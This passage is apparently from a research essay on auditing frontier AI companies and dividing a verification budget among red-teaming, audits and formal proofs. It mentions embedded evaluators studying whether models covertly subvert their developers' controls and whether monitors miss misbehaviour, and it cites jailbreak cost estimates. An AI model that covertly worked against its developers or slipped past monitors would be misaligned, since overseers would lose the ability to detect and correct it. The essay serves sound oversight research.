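### Assurance levels for companies

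Auditors of a company face a wider task, because some risks don't come from the model's answers. A thief might steal the model, or staff might give it too much freedom inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that cover the whole organisation, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports:

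| Level | Access and scope | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Use of the model through its programming interface, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Weeks | The best of current practice, recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Partial view of internal systems, more non-public information and risks across the company | Months | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
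| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | – | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | – | Not yet feasible |

The scheme raises time and access together, so comparing audits at different levels wouldn't show which of the two caused a difference in results. The levels are also a proposal based on practice in other industries. Brundage and colleagues did not measure how many more problems auditors find at AAL-2 than at AAL-1.

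Companies keep changing their systems during an audit, which is a disadvantage of longer audits that the hidden-objective games leave out. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would use occasional deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automatic monitoring for model behaviour and software settings. An auditor who spent four months on a single model could finish after its successor had come out, while findings from four months spent on the company's procedures would probably stay useful longer.

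### Auditors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of their projects have published durations, which differ as much as the first two assurance levels do.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can read the raw chains of thought of OpenAI's models (the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering) and study many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Its staff work on OpenAI's premises and accept no payment from the company, which covers computing, equipment and office space.

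Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). At $15,000 per person per month, the rate assumed earlier for the builders of Zero Energy, these two person-years of labour would cost $360,000. The team will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during staff use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Outsiders with a chat window could do much to answer only the second question.

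METR's project makes the most direct use of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can study records of what the model did, read the monitors' logs and sample from versions of the model saved during the run. The overlap between METR's findings and the monitors' would give a rough estimate of how much both missed, with the same weaknesses that such estimates had for browser bugs.

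Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of a promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

Nobody has published how many problems auditors of AI companies found in the first week, the second and the tenth, or how many they would have missed with less access. The OpenAI projects could provide some of this data. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the assessors also recorded the date of each finding and the access it required, the next buyer of an audit would have a first measurement of the returns to time and access.

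### Objections to deeper access

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Their training methods are valuable trade secrets, and some details of their safeguards would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues agree that much of this information should stay confidential, but point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A company can let a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

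Even when confidentiality works as intended, outsiders see less of the evidence. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Deeper access may therefore give the auditor much more confidence but the public only a little more. The agreements partly offset this by letting Transluce and Apollo explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce's complete findings also go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they at least reach people who oversee the company.

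Security is a more serious objection, since each additional person with access to a model's internals increases the risk of theft or sabotage. OpenAI addresses this by keeping the work on site and on its own devices, and by approving each member of Transluce's team. This lowers the risk of a leak but gives the company some control over who audits it. That control would be harder to abuse if the company published its reasons for any rejection.

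Concerns about cost are harder to answer because little is known about what the money buys. Deep audits take up the time of scarce specialists and of the company's own engineers, and AuditBench shows that an investigator can do worse with a more intrusive tool. Brundage and colleagues would limit the cost by asking only the most advanced companies for AAL-2 at first and by automating audit procedures where possible. A buyer can also require auditors to try their tools on models with planted problems before they request access to a real model. This would be cheap compared with months on site, and it would show whether the auditors can use the access they request.

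## How to divide a verification budget

Developers have to decide how much to spend on audits without knowing what an extra week of auditing adds. Money spent on an audit can't go to red-teaming or a proof, so the decision depends on how the methods compare. The aim is to remove as much expected loss as possible within the budget. Expected loss is the probability of each failure multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over all failures.

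### The rule for diminishing returns

Let xᵢ be the spending on method i, and fᵢ(xᵢ) the expected loss it removes. A developer with budget B wants to maximize Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σ xᵢ = B. If every method has diminishing returns, the last unit spent on each funded method should remove the same amount of expected loss. If the last unit spent on red-teaming removed more than the last unit spent on auditing, the developer could gain by moving a unit from auditing to red-teaming. A method should get no money if its first unit would remove less than the last unit spent elsewhere.

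In an invented example, a developer faces an expected loss of $10 million. One unit of spending is $10,000 and one unit of loss is $100,000, so the expected loss is 100 units. Spending x units on red-teaming removes 10·ln(1 + x) units of loss, and spending y units on an audit removes 6·ln(1 + y). The last unit spent on red-teaming removes about 10/(1 + x) units of loss, and the last unit spent on the audit removes about 6/(1 + y). With a budget of 70 units, these two amounts are equal when x is 44 and y is 26. The last unit spent on either then removes about 0.22 units of loss, and the whole plan removes 57.8.

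### Methods that pay off only when complete

Now suppose the developer can also buy a proof, which removes 25 units of loss, but only if the developer spends 60 on it. The table gives the best plans with and without the proof.

| Budget | Red-teaming | Audit | Proof | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 44 | 26 | – | 57.8 |
| 70 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 60 | 54.2 |
| 100 | 62.75 | 37.25 | – | 63.4 |
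| 100 | 25.25 | 14.75 | 60 | 74.2 |

Funding the proof takes 60 units from the other methods. With a budget of 70, those methods then remove 28.7 fewer units of loss, which is more than the 25 that the proof removes. With a budget of 100, they remove only 14.2 fewer, because the extra money would have gone into red-teaming and auditing at low returns. Without the proof, the best split of a budget B removes 16·ln(B + 2) plus a constant. With the proof, the other methods have B − 60 to spend, so the total is 16·ln(B − 58) plus the same constant plus 25. The two totals are equal when B is just under 74.

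A developer can't find this switch with the equal-returns rule. The first unit spent on the proof removes nothing, so a developer who adjusts the budget a little at a time will never start the proof. Comparing average returns doesn't work either. The proof removes 0.42 per unit, almost twice as much as the last unit of red-teaming at a budget of 70, but funding the proof would also displace early units of red-teaming, which remove far more. The developer has to work out the best complete plan with the proof and the best one without it, then compare the totals.

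The best plan also changes abruptly at a budget of 74, where adding the proof cuts red-teaming from about 46 units to 9. Proofs of real systems have a similar threshold, as the seL4 and UCLA projects showed. So does any test that needs an expensive environment before its first run.

### Why a second method can beat more of the first

The example simply adds up what each method removes, which assumes that no two methods catch the same faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give a more general formula. Let Lᵢ be the expected loss from fault i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the chances that methods A and B miss it. If the two methods work separately, the loss left after using both is

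Σ Lᵢ aᵢ bᵢ.

Using method A twice instead leaves a loss of Σ Lᵢ aᵢ². Because (aᵢ − bᵢ)² is never negative, aᵢbᵢ is never more than the average of aᵢ² and bᵢ². Using each method once therefore leaves no more loss than the average of using A twice and using B twice. If using A twice and using B twice leave the same loss, using each once leaves less, unless each fault is as hard for A to detect as for B.

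Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Of the students included in the analysis, 27 read the code and 36 tested the running program. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate how many faults two people would leave:

| Who looks for faults | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 | Missed overall |
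|---|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |

Code readers did better than testers on average, but pairing a reader with a tester instead of a second reader still cut the share of missed faults by more than a fifth. The two groups had trouble with different faults. About 94% of testers missed one fault in the second program that only 15% of readers missed, while 78% of readers missed another that only 28% of testers missed.

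The experiment used students and only sixteen faults, and it counted every fault equally, however dangerous. A second method can also be so weak that repeating the first works better. If method A misses 10% of every kind of fault and method B misses 60%, using A twice leaves 1% of faults and using one of each leaves 6%.

Littlewood and colleagues show that when several methods are equally good per unit of cost, the best plan spreads effort as evenly as possible among them. Their model can also help plan for a new system whose faults nobody has found yet. In the railway data, readers missed 70% of the faults that involved train subroutes, and testers missed 29%. Readers missed 33% of all other faults, and testers missed 55%. Using only these averages, the model predicts that one reader and one tester would leave 18.8% of faults, almost the same as the estimate from the individual faults. A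 developer with similar records could choose methods according to the kinds of fault it expects.

Overlap between methods also affects the invented budget. At 70 units, red-teaming removes 38% of the expected loss and the audit removes 20%, which gives a total of 57.8% before rounding if they don't overlap. If the audit is equally likely to catch any part of the loss, whether or not red-teaming has caught it, the total falls to about 50%. If red-teaming also finds everything the audit finds, the total is only 38%. If all three methods overlap by chance, as in the 50% case, the budget at which the proof becomes worthwhile rises from 74 to about 81 units.

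To use the formula, you need to know each method's chance of missing each kind of fault. A single overlap figure, like one from Google's comparison of a fuzzer and a language model, can support using both tools but isn't enough to determine how to divide the budget between them.

### How large the total budget should be

At a budget of 70, the developer's last $10,000 removes about $22,000 of expected loss, so a larger budget would pay for itself. With no budget limit, the developer would buy the proof and continue with the other methods until the last dollar removed a dollar of expected loss. That plan costs about $2.2 million, 22% of the original $10 million expected loss.

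Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked whether there is a general limit on this percentage. They considered a company that would suffer a loss L in an attack that succeeded. Without extra protection, an attack succeeds with probability v, and after spending z it succeeds with probability S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit,

(v − S(z, v))·L − z.

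Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the company likes. For two families of such curves, they proved that the optimal amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

One of the families falls exponentially, S = v·e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The last dollar removes exactly a dollar of expected loss when kvL·e^(−kz) = 1, so the best amount to spend is z = ln(kvL)/k. With u = kvL, this amount as a share of expected loss is ln(u)/u, which reaches its maximum of 1/e when u = e. The share is smaller if spending is less effective than that, because much of it isn't worth its cost, and also if spending is more effective, because the company needs less of it.

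In the same family, the most vulnerable system is not always the best one to spend the most on, because the value of spending depends on how much loss it would remove, not on how much loss there is. With a potential loss of $400,000 and a particular value for the effectiveness of spending, Gordon and Loeb found that protection was worthwhile only when v was between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it protection removes too little risk for its cost.

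The 37% limit does not hold for every curve. Suppose a proof costs $900,000 and removes an expected loss of $1 million that nothing cheaper can reduce. It is worth buying, although it costs 90% of the loss. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, published in 2006. Hausken studied curves with other shapes, including one where returns first rise and then fall. On that curve, the best amount to spend is zero at low vulnerability, then jumps to a substantial sum as vulnerability increases. When returns are constant or keep rising, the best choice is to spend either nothing or the maximum.

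Hausken's curves broke Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, but Willemson found that the limit can fail even when those assumptions hold. On the curve S = v(1 − z/b)ᵏ, spending b removes the risk. As k approaches 2, the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb require that the risk never reach zero, so Willemson modified the curve slightly to meet that condition without changing the best spending. Without one of the smoothness conditions, k can approach 1 and the best spending can approach 100% of the expected loss.

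*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) describes a more useful condition that later mathematicians found. The 37% limit holds if the curve is log-convex, meaning that the percentage of the remaining risk that each dollar removes never rises. Random testing with a fixed method meets this condition. In the discovery formula, each test removes a constant percentage of the expected risk from any one fault. As testing eliminates the common faults, the rare ones make up more of the remaining risk, so each test removes a smaller percentage of the total.

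The 37% limit is a reasonable guide for ordinary fuzzing or repeated sampling if every test costs the same and repairs are cheap. It is a poor guide for a proof, a new test environment or a red team that improves as it learns. Gordon and Loeb exclude new fixed costs and catastrophic losses from their model. A fixed cost equal to 20% of the expected loss would raise the limit from 37% to 57% of that loss, if the spending was still worthwhile.

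### Spending against an attacker

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker does not react to the defence. A real attacker may try more often, look elsewhere or give up. They also need only one fault that the defender has missed. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson gives the example of a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from the stated assumptions.) To have a 90% chance of finding that bug first, the defender would need 2.3 billion hours of testing.

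Anderson's example exaggerates the attacker's advantage by making every bug equally hard to find. If bugs vary in difficulty, a defender with more resources removes the easy ones, which are the ones the attacker would probably have found. On the logarithmic curve from fuzzing, an attacker with 1,000 hours against the defender's 10 million expects to find 0.00014 times as many new bugs as the defender finds in each doubling of effort. The attacker therefore has almost no chance of finding a bug in a program that yields one per doubling, but would expect to find more than one in a program that yields 10,000. Anderson's pessimism is justified for very large, buggy systems but not for small, well-tested ones.

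Anderson suggests alternatives to finding bugs one at a time. A single change, such as a new compiler, may remove a class of bugs, and engineers can make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. These are reasons to look for repairs that fix many faults at once and to spend heavily from the verification budget on the few components that everything else depends on.

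A defender can also aim to make attacks unprofitable. In Ebel and Mitra's model, each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, and a successful attack earns G. The attacker stops trying when s falls below about c/G, because an attempt then costs more than it earns on average. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence".

In one of their illustrations, a successful attack costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, while each attempt costs the attacker 1. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.75/(1 + z) if the defender spends z. The calculations below use their formulas:

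| Defender's spending | Attacker's best number of attempts | Chance of a successful attack | Defender's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.7, the best amount in Gordon and Loeb's model | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 6.9, the price of deterrence | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

Moderate spending makes the attacker try harder. Full deterrence costs four times what Gordon and Loeb's model recommends spending, but it gives the lowest total cost. With other numbers, the best budget can be moderate or zero. As with a proof, a small change in circumstances can cause a large change in the best budget.

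For AI models, cost-to-break estimates provide the attacker's cost in the deterrence condition. A jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs an estimated $102 to $206, which would deter only an attacker who expected to gain less than that. An attacker who can sell or share a jailbreak gains more from it, so the defender has to raise the cost further. Deterrence also fails against attackers who don't need a profit, such as state-backed groups.

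Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect, because security teams do more than find, fix and prevent bugs, and because the saying implies that any imperfect defence is worthless. This is a good argument for spending some of the money on detecting and containing attacks. If quick detection halves the damage from a successful attack, it halves the expected loss even from faults that no verifier will find. It also lowers the value of finding more faults, so developers should plan the two budgets together.

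### When to stop and what to hold back

The earlier stopping rule for fuzzing depends on the cost of finding the next bug. Microsoft Research also gives a procedure for testers who can't estimate that cost. The testers calculate V, the value of finding one bug minus the cost of handling it. They stop once they have spent V without finding a bug that an attacker might exploit, and they restart the count each time they find one. With the earlier figures, V is $90,000, so a tester wastes at most that much after the worthwhile bugs run out.

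A developer with a limited budget should stop spending on a method, even if it is still profitable, once the money would remove more expected loss elsewhere. In the invented example with 70 units, the last dollar spent on either method removes $2.20 of expected loss, so fuzzing is worth funding only if a dollar spent on it removes at least as much.

Tests meant to provide assurance need a fixed stopping point. A system that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 independent trials in a test. If its developer can run the test ten times without changing the system, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 40%. The developer and evaluator should agree in advance on the number of trials and on what happens after a failure.

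New techniques, such as the language-model searches of heavily fuzzed code, are a reason not to spend the whole budget at once. In the invented example without the proof, holding back 10 of the 70 units means removing 2.4 fewer units of loss. Suppose a new technique might appear during the year, and spending a further w units on it would remove 8·ln(1 + w) units of loss. Spending the reserve of 10 on it would then remove 19.2. The reserve is worthwhile if the chance of such a technique is above about one in eight, even if the developer loses any money unspent at the end of the year. If the developer can spend unused money on the old methods instead, holding it back only delays that work.

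Holding back a reserve gives up more loss reduction once the developer has committed to a proof. A developer who spends 60 of a budget of 100 on the proof and holds back 10 removes 4.4 fewer units of loss than one who holds back nothing, so the new technique must have a chance of about 23% to justify the reserve. A reserve that left too little money to finish the proof would be even worse.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for fixing a total before knowing how best to use it. Its economic model divides an AI company's computing power among safety research, research on more capable models, and customers. Among the rules tested, committing a constant share to safety before the safety technology is known loses little, unless safety work also makes models more capable. But when the safety compute comes from customers, in the baseline case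 it is better to use more of it early. Safety research builds knowledge that remains useful, whereas test results go out of date when the model or the search methods change, so the case for a reserve is stronger for testing than for research.

### Tools that several developers can share

A proof that is too expensive for one developer may be worth buying if two split the cost. Suppose two developers use the same software and each has a budget of 70. The proof would remove 25 units of loss for each of them. If they split its cost, each pays 30 and has 40 left for red-teaming and auditing. Each then removes 74.2 units of loss, compared with 57.8 without sharing the cost. Gordon and Loeb left out cases in which one investment protects several assets.

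When two developers could share a proof, each may wait for the other to pay for it, because the one who doesn't pay can spend all 70 units on other methods and remove 82.8. As a result, they may never start the proof. Anderson cites a similar observation by the economist Hal Varian, that people who might spend $100 to protect their own computer are unlikely to spend even $1 to prevent others from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. A government, an industry group or a company large enough to benefit even if it pays alone can solve the problem by paying. Google, for example, publishes the code of Fuzzilli, its JavaScript fuzzer, and runs OSS-Fuzz for open-source projects.

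Some verification tools keep their value better than others when developers share them. A proof about a common library stays valid however many people use it, until the library changes. A published set of jailbreak prompts becomes less informative once developers train their models on it, and attackers can use it too. Pooled money is therefore better spent on proofs, test environments and grading software than on fixed lists of attacks.

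### Objections to the rule

Developers rarely know the return curves in advance, but for methods with diminishing returns, a rough split is good enough as long as every useful method gets a reasonable share. In the example with 70 units, splitting the money evenly between red-teaming and auditing would remove 57.3 units, less than 1% below the best plan. Giving the larger amount to the wrong method would remove only about 4% less than the best plan, while putting everything into red-teaming would remove 26% less. Developers can also release the money in instalments and adjust the split as results arrive.

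Uncertainty about a method does more harm when the method has a threshold. With a budget of 100, a developer who spends 60 on a proof and then abandons it removes 49.2 units, compared with 63.4 under the plan that skips the proof. Some proof projects have stopped far short of completion, so a developer should first pay for a small pilot, such as a proof of one component. The developer should also keep enough money to finish if the full proof costs more than planned.

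Another objection is that people who are paid to find faults will look for the ones that are easiest to count. In Google's comparison, the leading tool changed with the counting method, so each method would have rewarded a different kind of work. A developer can reduce the problem by having separate people run the acceptance test, and by hiding known faults in the system to see how many the testers find. Neither remedy is perfect; planted faults, for example, may be easier to find than real ones.

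Verification spending also depends on who pays for the harm when a system fails. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. An AI developer that would pay for only a tenth of the harm its model could do will count only a tenth of the expected loss, so if it follows the allocation rule it will stop spending far too early. Liability rules, insurance requirements or regulation can bring the loss it counts closer to the total loss to everyone.

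The benefit of combining methods also shrinks if they share blind spots. In earlier experiments, programs that separate teams had written for the same task tended to fail together, because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* clear evidence that using several such programs increases reliability, but no agreement on how much. Verification methods can also miss the same faults when two red teams use the same public attacks, or when one language model helps to write the code, test it and audit it. If 10% of the expected loss comes from faults that none of the available methods can find, dividing the budget differently will not remove that 10%. Developers can lower it only by using a new method or by limiting what the system can do when it fails.

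The rule is hardest to apply to severe losses. A trillion-dollar disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $1 million a year, but if the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million. Testing can seldom distinguish such small probabilities, so the calculation can justify budgets that differ by a factor of 100. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because their model assumes a company that cares only about average outcomes, and few people would treat a small chance of ruin that way. Gaynor warns that an economic approach can lead a company to conclude that it has "rigorously determined" that its system is secure when its attackers would disagree.

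Regulators can avoid putting a price on catastrophe by requiring a minimum level of assurance, as aviation regulators do. The developer then looks for the cheapest plan that meets the standard, and the equal-returns rule still applies to any methods with diminishing returns. But somebody has to choose the standard, and nobody yet knows how to verify that an AI model meets one as strict as aviation's.

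### What AI companies disclose about their spending

Outsiders can't check whether AI companies follow any of this advice, because the companies publish little about what they spend on verification. The most relevant figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research and development carried out by AI itself used about 12%.

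The 6% is a share of one week's research computing, not of the computing that serves customers. It includes safety research as well as verification, and leaves out staff and outside contractors. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, which is only an assumption, 6% would be about $300 million a quarter.

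Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have outside evaluators work on its premises and monitor such figures. The AI Futures Project, whose proposal Gan cites, would go further and set a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. A minimum would stop competition from squeezing out safety work, but it could also reward a company for filling its quota with easy, repetitive tests. Reporting separate figures for red-teaming, proofs, audits and repairs, along with what each had found, would make it possible to estimate the return curves that the allocation rule needs.
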